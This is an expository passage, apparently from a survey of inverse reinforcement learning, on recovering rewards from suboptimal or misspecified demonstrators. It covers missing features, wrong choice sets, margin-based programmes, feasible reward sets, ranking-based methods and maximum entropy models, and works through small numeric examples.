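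This bound assumes that the demonstrator is optimal for some weighting of the features, so it does not cover a missing feature or a bad habit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a bound that allows for a misspecified model. It limits how much the fitted behaviour can differ from the demonstrator's actual behaviour, measured by the squared Hellinger distance between the two probability distributions. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Another part depends on how far the actual behaviour is from the closest model in the class, and does not shrink with n. Going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 removes about 99% of the first part and none of the second. Even when both are small, the bound only guarantees that the model predicts behaviour well, and the reward may still be wrong.

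### Features missing from the class

A missing feature can do more harm the more the demonstrator cares about it. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, scale the vector of true weights to length 1 and define the *teaching risk* as the length of the part that the observer's features cannot capture. If the driver's weights are 0.48 on speed, 0.64 on comfort and 0.6 on the view, an observer without the view feature has a teaching risk of 0.6. A policy that matches the driver's speed and comfort perfectly can fall short of the driver's true return by up to 0.6 times the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies.

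They illustrate the danger with a row of five cells whose rewards rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The observer can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image goes left and visits the middle cell just as often, so an observer who matches that feature could learn either policy. If the observer might learn the mirror image, it is safer to learn from a mediocre demonstrator who stays near the middle than from an optimal one.

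Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever the teaching risk is positive, a demonstrator who is optimal under the true reward looks suboptimal under every reward the observer can express, except one that is zero everywhere. If the risk is small, some reward makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal. The proof of the first result assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. With finitely many states and actions, this set has corners, and a policy at a corner is optimal for a whole range of weights, so a missing feature may cause no misfit. The commuter who likes the view from the direct train is an example, because a strong dislike of changing trains explains the same choices.

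A robot can use a misfit as a warning. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate the inverse temperature β together with the reward weights. They fix the length of the weight vector, because doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions. If the best β is low for every set of weights, the person looks almost random under every reward the robot can represent, and they take this as a sign that the robot's features are inadequate. In the driver example, every allowed reward gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e^β), which is highest at β = 0, so the method would give this warning whether the cause was the view, ignorance of A or habit.

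In a test of the idea, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low under every reward.

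Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. In the second, participants had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature summed the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the optimal movement was to drop straight down and then slide just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which made single demonstrations look noisy even though the robot had the right feature. Pooling all 12 demonstrations recovered the correct weights.

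Bobu and colleagues also studied physical corrections, in which a person pushes the robot's arm while it is moving. With 12 more participants, the estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). A user study, also with 12 people, then compared a robot that treated every correction as reliable with one that learned less from corrections with a low β. When people corrected something outside the robot's features, the second robot ended up closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). When the robot had the relevant feature, there was no significant difference. In the cases it could not represent, the second robot had only avoided wrongly changing its other weights and still had not learned what people wanted.

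To learn what is missing, the robot needs a different kind of input. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) ask the person to guide the robot from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes how a neural network learns the feature from such a path by giving each state a higher value than the states after it. A path of 21 states provides 210 ordered pairs for training. The robot asks for these paths when β falls below a threshold, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and then uses the original correction to adjust that weight. This works when the person knows what is missing and can demonstrate it. If β is low because the person was careless, the robot will ask for a feature it does not need.

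Sometimes the feature is in the class but the demonstrations barely reflect it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and pays little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. In their model, each feature has its own β, and behaviour depends only on the product of that β and the feature's weight, so inattention to the laptop looks the same as indifference to it. They look for features whose values vary widely between demonstrations, tell the person which ones they are, and ask for new demonstrations with those features in mind, which is similar to telling the driver about route A.

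In simulation, with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five more, asking about the features the method picked out generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random ones. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature improved the recovered reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first made it worse by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result supports naming the feature when asking for demonstrations but doesn't show how well the method detects neglected features with real people.

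*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this kind of detection to correct the robot's initial estimate and to choose which questions to ask about people's preferences. Both methods start from a fixed list of candidate features. They could detect that a driver had neglected comfort, but not that the driver liked a scenic view if scenery wasn't on the list.

### Options the demonstrator never had

A person can look irrational because the observer is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

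They simulated this kind of error in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal worth 2 points. In each trial, a simulated person chose the best path from one set of options while the robot assumed a different set. They then measured regret, the return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. They defined five kinds of mismatch and ran 24 trials of each. The table shows three of the five kinds.

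| Could the person choose the best path? | The robot's assumed options | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of the person's options, plus others | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | All of the person's options, plus others | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| No | Some of the person's options, plus others | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch. Most errors were harmless, but a few were disastrous. Regret can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes moves the robot closer to the true reward by chance. In the worst cases, the person had picked the better of two bad paths, but every other path in the robot's assumed set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long paths and lava.

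The driver who does not know about A is in the same position. If the observer believes that the options were A and B, the driver seems to have picked the worse one, and with negative weights allowed the observer wrongly infers that the driver dislikes speed and comfort. Now suppose the observer also includes a route C, which scores 1 for speed and 1 for comfort and which the driver did know about. Choosing B over C is evidence that the driver likes speed and comfort, and it exactly offsets the apparent choice of B over A. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that the driver is indifferent, which is still wrong but much less dangerous. This helps to explain why Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming a large set of options, which is more likely to include those the person really did reject.

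Most of their option sets were random, so the averages do not show how often such errors would occur with real people. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed other paths were possible too. The regret was 0.666.

The observer can also be wrong about what the actions lead to. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that if the observer has the wrong dynamics, none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The same is true if the discount is wrong, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. These results are about recovering exactly the same optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the dynamics or discount to usually lead to similar policies.

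### Why a wider class does not settle the matter

An observer who finds a misfit may be tempted to enlarge the reward class until it disappears. With an unrestricted class, this always works. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits the Boltzmann model exactly. To construct the reward, take the logarithm of each action's probability, divide by β, and call the result Q(s, a). Then set

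R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max Q(s′, b) ], with the maximum over the actions b available in s′

Under this reward, the optimal long-run value of each action is Q, and the Boltzmann formula reproduces the original probabilities. If a driver takes B on 90% of trips and β is 1, B receives 2.2 points more than A. The observer would get the same figure whether the driver likes the view, has never heard of A or acts out of habit.

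Under the entropy model, α times the logarithm of each action's probability is already such a reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every other reward on states and actions that fits differs from it only by potential shaping, averaged over the dynamics, with one free number v(s) for each state:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

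For example, with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards. Since every such policy has some reward that fits it, a perfect fit is no evidence that the recovered reward is right, or even that the demonstrator is pursuing a reward.

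A narrower class of rewards can fail to fit the demonstrations, so its fit is a real test, but the class may exclude the true reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in the choice of behavioural model. Assuming that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, rather than nearly optimal, leaves fewer candidate rewards. This reduces the uncertainty that the observer can calculate but increases the risk of an error that the observer cannot.

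Even an unrestricted class may contain no reward that fits the demonstrator's behavior in two environments with different dynamics. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, the two policies have 60 independent probabilities, and the same 40 reward values have to fit all of them. Most pairs of policies would not fit any single reward. Finding one that fits both is much better evidence than a perfect fit in one environment, although a demonstrator with the same habit or blind spot in both could still mislead the observer.

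Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments in which to observe the demonstrator. Their algorithm first observes the demonstrator in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The algorithm assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it chooses environments to measure those weights more accurately. If the view is not among the features, the algorithm has no basis for choosing the environment in which a wall hides it.

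## Margins, slack and sets of near-fitting rewards

An observer can relax the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal instead of widening the reward class. Optimality requires the demonstrator's return to be at least as high as that of every alternative policy, which gives one inequality per alternative. When no reward in the class satisfies all the inequalities, the observer must decide which may fail and by how much, and that decision can determine the recovered reward.

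Suppose there are two features and the demonstrator's feature expectations are (1, 1). The three other possible policies have feature expectations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.2, 1.2). Each reward in the class puts weight ω on the first feature and 1 − ω on the second, with ω between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's return is 1 for every ω, and the alternatives earn 2ω, 2 − 2ω and 1.2. The policy (1.2, 1.2) always does better than the demonstrator, so no reward in the class fits.

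### A linear programme with a penalty on reward size

Many state rewards R satisfy Ng and Russell's condition for the demonstrator to be optimal. As The Gradient explains, their method picks one by maximising

Σ (value of the demonstrator's action − value of the next best action) − λ Σ |R(s)|

where both sums run over the states and a cap limits the size of each reward. The first sum favours rewards that clearly separate the demonstrator's policy from others. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, which *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes as "simpler".

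Doubling every reward doubles both the margin and the penalty, so once λ exceeds the largest margin available per unit of total reward, the best solution is zero reward everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to set λ to get the sparsest reward without crossing that threshold. The penalty reflects the observer's preference for simple explanations, so a reward of zero in some state is weak evidence that the demonstrator does not care about that state.

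The choice of reward class can matter a lot. In an experiment in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the recovered reward was much closer to the true one when the reward class limited the sum of the absolute weights. The paper's explanation is that this limit favours sparse rewards, which suited the task. The limit helped even in a version of the method that ignored constraints the demonstrator was obeying and so reproduced the behaviour badly.

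If the demonstrator is suboptimal under every nonzero reward in the class, inequalities without slack leave only the zero reward, as in the example with two features. If negative weights are allowed in that example, the only other rewards that fit have equal negative weights on both features. These can represent the opposite of what the demonstrator wants, as with the driver who took route B.

Ng and Russell called suboptimal demonstrators an important open problem. For large state spaces, they replaced the strict inequalities with soft penalties, in case optimality "isn't feasible" (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). One way to do this is to add up the demonstrator's margins over all the alternatives, counting negative margins double. In the example, this sum is highest at ω = 0.5, which seems reasonable.

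But the sum also depends on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose the observer adds two more policies, (1.9, 0) and (1.8, 0). Neither is better than (2, 0) under any reward in the class, so they add no new requirement. But the weight on the first feature that maximizes the sum falls from 0.5 to 0, because the sum grows with the demonstrator's margin over these two policies. With all the weight on the second feature, the demonstrator's suboptimality gap is 1, five times the smallest gap available. Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories adds a policy to its list in every round, so the list depends partly on which policies the search finds along the way.

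Later versions put the slack elsewhere. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires the demonstrator's action to beat each alternative by one unit, but gives every state and action its own slack variable that allows a shortfall. A slack above 1 means the demonstrator's choice is worse than the alternative under the recovered reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* also handles recorded behaviour strongly inconsistent with optimality, such as alternating between conflicting subgoals.

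### What the smallest weights mean

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, choose the reward weights by solving a quadratic programme. For a single demonstration, it is

minimise ½(ω₁² + ω₂² + …) + C × slack

subject to: demonstrator's return + slack ≥ return of y + L(y), for every policy y

The loss L(y) measures how far the policy y departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the map cells that y visits and the demonstrator did not. The demonstration must therefore outscore a very different policy by a wide margin, but a near copy by only a small one. The constant C sets the penalty on slack. Because L is never negative, the slack is at least as large as the demonstrator's suboptimality gap under the chosen weights.

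The squared weights fix the scale of the reward. Without them, the programme could take any reward that fits and multiply it by a number large enough to meet any margin. Finding the smallest weights that achieve a given margin is equivalent to finding the largest margin for weights of a given length. Small weights therefore do not mean that the demonstrator cares little about the outcome.

The ratio between the weights also depends on the units, so it is less meaningful than it looks. Suppose the demonstrator beats the only alternative by one unit on each of two features, and the required margin is 1. The smallest weights that meet it are 0.5 and 0.5. If the observer records the first feature in units a tenth as large, the demonstrator leads by 10 and 1, and the smallest weights are 10/101 and 1/101. Converted back to the original units, the first feature now counts 100 times as much as the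 second. The reward with the smallest weights depends on the units even when the demonstrator is optimal, unlike the reward with the smallest policy gradient.

If no reward fits, the loss function can determine which weights the programme returns. In the two-feature example, suppose all three alternatives have a loss of 1. The programme then returns zero weights, because a mixture of (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, so no weights can make the demonstrator better than both.

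Now suppose (2, 0) has a loss of 2 because its path looks less like the demonstration, while (0, 2) has a loss of 1 and (1.2, 1.2) a loss of 0.5. With C = 1 and non-negative weights, the programme returns a weight of 0 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second. The demonstrator has not changed and treats the two features symmetrically, so the recovered preference comes entirely from the observer's judgement of which departures are worse.

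Ratliff and colleagues write that their method aims to mimic behaviour and is "agnostic about a real underlying MDP [Markov decision process] or reward function", so they do not present the weights as the demonstrator's goal. Their guarantee also concerns behaviour. When examples arrive one at a time and some weights fit all of them with the required margin, the total loss of the planned paths grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so the average loss falls towards zero. If no weights fit perfectly, they report only a weaker guarantee relative to the best weights.

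The experiments support the method as a tool for imitation. A planner using costs learned from one example path on a satellite image followed roads in a region it had not seen, and when the costs were learned from a different path, it stayed hidden among trees. A classifier trained to predict the next move directly was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its errors produced paths that matched the demonstrations poorly. Costs that a trainer assigned by hand to regions of the map looked sensible but also led to worse paths.

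### Matching or beating a demonstrator without knowing its reward

Abbeel and Ng's method matches feature expectations and does not need the demonstrator to be optimal. In each round, it chooses a reward weight vector of length at most one that maximizes the margin by which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far.

Suppose the first policy the algorithm finds in the example has feature expectations (1.2, 1.2). No positive weights give the demonstrator an advantage over this policy, so the algorithm returns a weight of −0.71 on each feature. These weights would badly misdescribe what the demonstrator wants, but they serve their purpose of leading the search to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The learner can then toss a coin once at the start and follow one or the other. Its feature expectations are (1, 1), so its average reward equals the demonstrator's under any weights, though it never behaves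 like the demonstrator.

The guarantee that the learner does about as well as the demonstrator weakens gradually if the reward class is slightly wrong. Abbeel and Ng state that if the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most e in any state, the learner's extra shortfall is proportional to e. The constant of proportionality can be large because errors add up over time. With a discount of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can change a policy's return by 1, and the difference between two policies' returns by 2.

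Matching the demonstrator is a modest aim when (1.2, 1.2) is better under every reward in the class. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights least favourable to it. The learner maximises its advantage over the demonstrator in that worst case:

max over π, min over ω, of ω · μ(π) − ω · μ(demonstrator)

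In the example, the best choice is (1.2, 1.2), which improves on the demonstrator by 0.2 whatever the weights are. The demonstrator's smallest suboptimality gap under any reward in the class is also 0.2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the largest guaranteed improvement and the smallest gap are always equal. So if the gap is at least 0.2 under every reward in the class, some policy improves on the demonstrator by at least 0.2 under all of them, and the learner can find it without knowing which reward is true.

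This requires the true reward to be in the class. Suppose the demonstrator also enjoys a view, a feature the class omits, which scores 1 for the demonstrator's policy and 0 for (1.2, 1.2). If the true weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the demonstrator earns 1 and the policy at (1.2, 1.2) earns 0.96. The misfit was evidence of the missing feature, and the learner did worse than the demonstrator because it treated the misfit as room for improvement.

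### How large a gap to allow

An observer can keep every reward under which the demonstrator is optimal, or within a stated gap of optimal, instead of picking one. These rewards form the *feasible reward set*. In the example, no reward fits if the allowed gap ε is below 0.2. For ε from 0.2 up to 1, the set contains every weight from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2.

| Allowed gap | Weights on the first feature that fit | Best policies under those weights |
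|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None | None |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | (1.2, 1.2), with a tie at each end |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1.2, 1.2) |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1.2, 1.2) |

At 0.2, the data give no reason to prefer one weight between 0.4 and 0.6 over another, but this hardly affects the choice of action because (1.2, 1.2) is at least tied for best under all of them. At 0.5, the best choice depends on which of the remaining rewards is used.

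An observer who uses the smallest gap that leaves any reward in the set is assuming that the demonstrator is as competent as the reward class permits. If the true weight is 0.75, the demonstrator's real gap is 0.5, and a set built with a gap of 0.2 excludes the true reward. The observer cannot determine how large the gap should be from this one demonstrator's behaviour, and so needs information from elsewhere.

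### Adding worse demonstrators to an optimal one

Poor demonstrations can be useful when the observer knows a limit on how poor they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an observer who watches one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones, and who knows an upper limit on how far each of the others falls short of optimal performance. The paper gives the example of a racing team with professional drivers, test drivers and beginners.

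The commuter who always takes the direct train, for example, reveals only that w is at least 4. Suppose a colleague with the same preferences always takes the connecting train, and the observer knows that the colleague loses at most 6 points per trip by doing so. The loss is w − 4, so w is at most 10. Because its loss is limited, the colleague's mistake gives the observer an upper limit that the first commuter's choice did not, and w must lie between 4 and 10.

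Poiani and colleagues prove the general version. Every reward that fits the optimal demonstrator is a potential shaping term minus a penalty for each action that demonstrator avoids. The limit on a worse demonstrator's loss caps the total penalty that its own policy would incur. A worse demonstrator therefore adds information only if it takes actions that the optimal one avoids and the limit on its loss is tight enough to rule out some of these rewards.

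Using the extra information requires more data. Suppose the colleague takes the connecting train on one day in ten and loses at most 0.6 points per trip on average. The limit on w is again 10, but an observer who has seen few trips might estimate the frequency at 5% to 15%, which puts the limit between 16 and 8. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem is never statistically easier than learning from the optimal demonstrator alone, and that it can be much harder when the worse demonstrators take some actions rarely. Their results are theoretical, and they leave practical algorithms to future work.

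### When every demonstrator is imperfect

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal demonstrator. The observer has K demonstrators and declares for each one a number εₖ, the most that its policy could fall short of optimal. The feasible reward set is the intersection

{ r : gap of demonstrator k under r ≤ εₖ, for every k from 1 to K }

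The rewards are non-negative and sum to one over all states and actions, and returns are averages per step, so gaps have a fixed scale. All the conditions are linear, so a standard solver can search the set. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and shrinks it exactly when the demonstrator's declared gap is smaller than its gap under some reward still in the set.

In the two-feature example, suppose one demonstrator always follows (2, 0) and the observer declares a gap of 0.2. This admits weights of 0.5 and above on the first feature. Another demonstrator always follows (0, 2), and the declared gap is 0.4, which admits weights of 0.6 and below. Weights from 0.5 to 0.6 satisfy both, and the best policy for them is (1.2, 1.2), which neither demonstrator followed.

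Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees of this kind. For any reward left in the set, both limit how far the truly optimal policy's return can fall below the best possible return.

The simpler guarantee assumes that some mixture of the demonstrators resembles the optimal policy. The optimal policy then falls short by at most the total difference between the shares of time that it and the mixture spend on each state and action, plus the mixture's average declared gap. If these are 0.06 and 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.08.

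The other guarantee requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator rules it out, but no demonstrator or mixture has to be close to optimal. That demonstrator's gap to the optimal policy must be close to its declared limit under some correct reward, and larger under the wrong one. The gap under the wrong reward then exceeds the limit, which excludes that reward from the set. In the example, the follower of (2, 0) has a gap of exactly 0.2 when the weight is 0.5. Under a weight of 0.3 its gap would be 0.8, which rules that weight out.

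The intersection is certain to contain the true reward only if the declared gaps are true upper bounds on the demonstrators' losses. Kim and colleagues state this as an assumption that the data do not exclude any reward they are trying to recover. Suppose the true weight is 0.5, so both demonstrators lose 0.2, but the observer declares a gap of 0 for the follower of (2, 0) and 0.8 for the follower of (0, 2). The intersection then runs from 0.6 to 0.7, and optimising almost any reward in it leads to (2, 0), which earns 1 when the best policy earns 1.2. The observer cannot detect this mistake from the data. If the observer had declared a gap of 0 for both demonstrators, the intersection would have been empty, which would have exposed the error.

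Declaring large gaps as a precaution avoids this error but leaves more wrong rewards in the set, and the guarantee that relies on coverage holds only if the declared gaps are nearly exact. It is hard to see how an observer could know the gaps without already knowing much of the reward. A racing team, for example, can time its drivers, but only because it already knows that lap time matters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable and suggest tuning them, starting with generous values and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. The theorems then no longer guarantee that the true reward is in the set.

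### Where averaging over demonstrators goes wrong

Kim and colleagues compare their approach with fitting a single reward to everyone's choices under the maximum causal entropy model, with a fixed inverse temperature β for each demonstrator. Their counterexample has two actions, the first of which is better. One good demonstrator picks the first action, say, 99% of the time, and many bad demonstrators always pick the second.

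Fitting the entropy model adds up evidence from all the demonstrators, so enough bad ones outweigh the good one. With β = 10 for the good demonstrator and β = 1 for the bad ones, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the recovered reward favour the wrong action by at least 0.5. In the feasible-set method, the bad demonstrators' declared gap of 1 excludes no rewards. If the good demonstrator has a declared gap of 0.01, no reward in the set favours the wrong action by more than about 0.01.

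The counterexample depends on treating people who always choose the worse action as weakly reliable guides to the better one. With a smaller β for these people, it would take more of them to produce the wrong result, about 2,000 if β were 0.01. The feasible-set method takes as given which demonstrator to trust.

Kim and colleagues ran simulations on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move an agent to another cell. In one test, each demonstrator knew about one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew about only one portal, so none was close to optimal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps (lower is better).

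| What the demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results for demonstrators who each knew one portal are the more impressive, because the method had to combine their partial knowledge. However, the comparison used β = 1 for every demonstrator, so it does not show what a better-tuned entropy model could do. The measure would also give a perfect score of zero to a reward that is the same everywhere, because every policy is optimal under such a reward. The feasible-set method includes a step that discourages these rewards, but a low score alone does not show that training on the recovered reward would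 produce good behaviour.

In a test on a language model, Kim and colleagues used a measure without this weakness. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score responses, using demonstrations from five simulated demonstrators. Each demonstrator knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls in place of the others. The measure was how often the model scored a correct response above one with at most one error. A constant reward would be right half the time. The feasible-set version was right 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five, while the entropy version averaged 32%. Kim and colleagues did not train a model to maximise these scores, so it is unknown whether the scores would hold up under optimisation.

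### Learning from ranked demonstrations

An observer may find it easier to say which of two demonstrations is better than to say how far each is from optimal. T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses such rankings. It finds a reward under which higher-ranked trajectories tend to have higher totals, with the probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i given by

exp(r(j)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

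where r(j) is the total reward of trajectory j.

Ranking demonstrations can help an observer find a policy better than any of them. In the example, suppose the observer knows that (1, 1) is better than two other attempts, (1.7, 0) and (0, 1.7). The weight on the first feature must then be between about 0.41 and 0.59, and every reward in that range makes (1.2, 1.2) the best policy. Kim and colleagues note that the theory behind ranking-based methods gives conditions for doing better than the demonstrators, not for recovering the reward. These methods also need one demonstration to be clearly better than another, so they can't be used when two people are equally good at different things.

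Their counterexample to ranking has three actions, and the first is best. A good demonstrator always takes the first action, two mediocre ones almost always take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The observer knows only that the other three are each better than the bad one. Two of those three comparisons favour the second action, so the fitted reward puts everything on it. This result depends on the ranking being incomplete. If the mediocre demonstrators take the first action 1% of the time, and the observer also knows that the good demonstrator is better than both of them, the fitted reward puts everything on the first action instead.

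D-REX, a related method by Brown, Goo and Niekum, needs no human ranking. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to it, and ranks the noisier versions lower. This works if random changes usually make the behaviour worse. If a commuter takes the wrong train every day, adding noise would sometimes put them on the right one, and D-REX would rank those better days lower.

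### Choosing one reward from the set

A planner usually needs a single reward, and a feasible set may contain useless ones, including constant rewards, which are the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a baseline policy by the largest average margin. The baseline is a policy that the observer believes to be much worse, such as acting at random. This method excludes constant rewards whenever the demonstrators outperform the baseline on average under another reward in the set, but it makes the choice depend on the baseline.

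With the demonstrators who follow (2, 0) and (0, 2), the set of weights ran from 0.5 to 0.6. A baseline with feature expectations (0.5, 0.2) gives a weight of 0.5, and a baseline with (0.2, 0.5) gives 0.6. At 0.6, (2, 0) ties with (1.2, 1.2), so a planner could return either.

Kim and colleagues also describe an optional constraint that penalises actions no demonstrator took, which keeps the reward from favouring unfamiliar behaviour. This constraint is sensible only if every part of the optimal behaviour appears in at least one demonstration.

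Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the centre of the set, for which they derive an explicit formula. A central reward avoids ties at the edges, but where the centre lies depends on how the observer measures rewards. With an allowed gap of 0.5 for the original demonstrator, the weight on the first feature ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The midpoint is 0.5, which makes (1.2, 1.2) the best policy. If the observer instead uses the ratio of the two weights, the same rewards range from 1/3 to 3 and the midpoint is 5/3. This corresponds to a weight of 0.625 on the first feature, which makes (2, 0) the best policy.

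If the observer only needs to decide how to act, it can compare policies across the whole set of rewards without choosing one reward. For weights from 0.25 to 0.75, the return of policy (1.2, 1.2) is at most 0.3 below the best available, while that of (2, 0) can be 1 point below.

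## Maximum entropy and the best-fitting noisy policy

Abbeel and Ng's learner can match the demonstrator's feature expectations by choosing at random between two policies, neither of which resembles the demonstrator's. Many other mixtures usually match them too, and the method gives no reason to prefer one. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the most random behaviour that matches, arguing that anything less random would add preferences that the features do not imply. This choice also yields a reward, even when the demonstrator is suboptimal under every reward in the class.

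### From matched averages to reward weights

Suppose a cyclist rides along a path at 0, 1 or 2 metres from its left edge, and the only feature is that distance. The average over many rides is 1.5 metres. The cyclist could produce this average by splitting the rides equally between 1 and 2 metres, or by riding at 0 on a quarter of them and at 2 on the rest. The most random distribution with this average puts 11.6% of rides at 0 metres, 26.8% at 1 and 61.6% at 2.

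In general, let f(τ) be the feature totals along a trajectory τ, and let μ_D be the demonstrator's average totals. When actions have predictable results, the problem is to choose the probabilities P(τ) that

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to: Σ P(τ) f(τ) = μ_D and Σ P(τ) = 1

The standard technique attaches a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. With multipliers ω for the features and ν for the total probability, the solution makes the slope with respect to every P(τ) zero:

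−log P(τ) − 1 + ω · f(τ) + ν = 0

So log P(τ) is ω · f(τ) plus a constant, which gives

P(τ) = exp(ω · f(τ)) / Z(ω), where Z(ω) is the sum of exp(ω · f) over all trajectories

Trajectories with equal values of ω · f are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability increases exponentially with ω · f. Ziebart and colleagues therefore treat the multipliers ω as reward weights. For the cyclist, each extra metre multiplies the probability by 2.3, so the weight is ln 2.3, or about 0.83.

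Apart from any goal, a multiplier is also the rate at which the greatest achievable randomness falls as the required feature average rises. With one feature, a multiplier of zero means only that the demonstrator's average matches that of purely random behaviour.

Maximum likelihood gives the same weights. Distributions of this form make up an *exponential family*, in which the log-probability is a weighted sum of features minus a normalising constant. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

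ω · μ_D − log Z(ω)

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to ω is the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_D, minus the feature expectations under the fitted distribution. The log-likelihood is concave, so it peaks where the two sets of expectations match, which is the constraint in the original problem. The algorithm starts with some weights, computes the behaviour they imply, and raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator accumulates more of than that behaviour does. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that maximising the likelihood also works when the reward is a neural network, but that the feature-matching argument then no longer applies.

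Choosing the most random distribution over whole routes is an assumption about behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann driver who chooses afresh at each fork would take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the maximum entropy model is fitted to that driver's trips, it assigns the separate route ln 2 (about 0.69) more reward than each of the others, even though the driver values all three equally.

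### Why random dynamics need the causal version

When actions have uncertain results, a trajectory's probability depends on chance as well as on the demonstrator. The 2008 paper approximates this probability by multiplying exp(ω · f(τ)) by the probability of the transitions along the way. The model then ranks risky actions by the logarithm of their average exponentiated reward, which is higher than their average reward. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the resulting bias with an agent that can take a long, safe path or a shortcut that may end badly. The model can assign the shortcut a high probability if one possible result is good enough, however rarely that result occurs.

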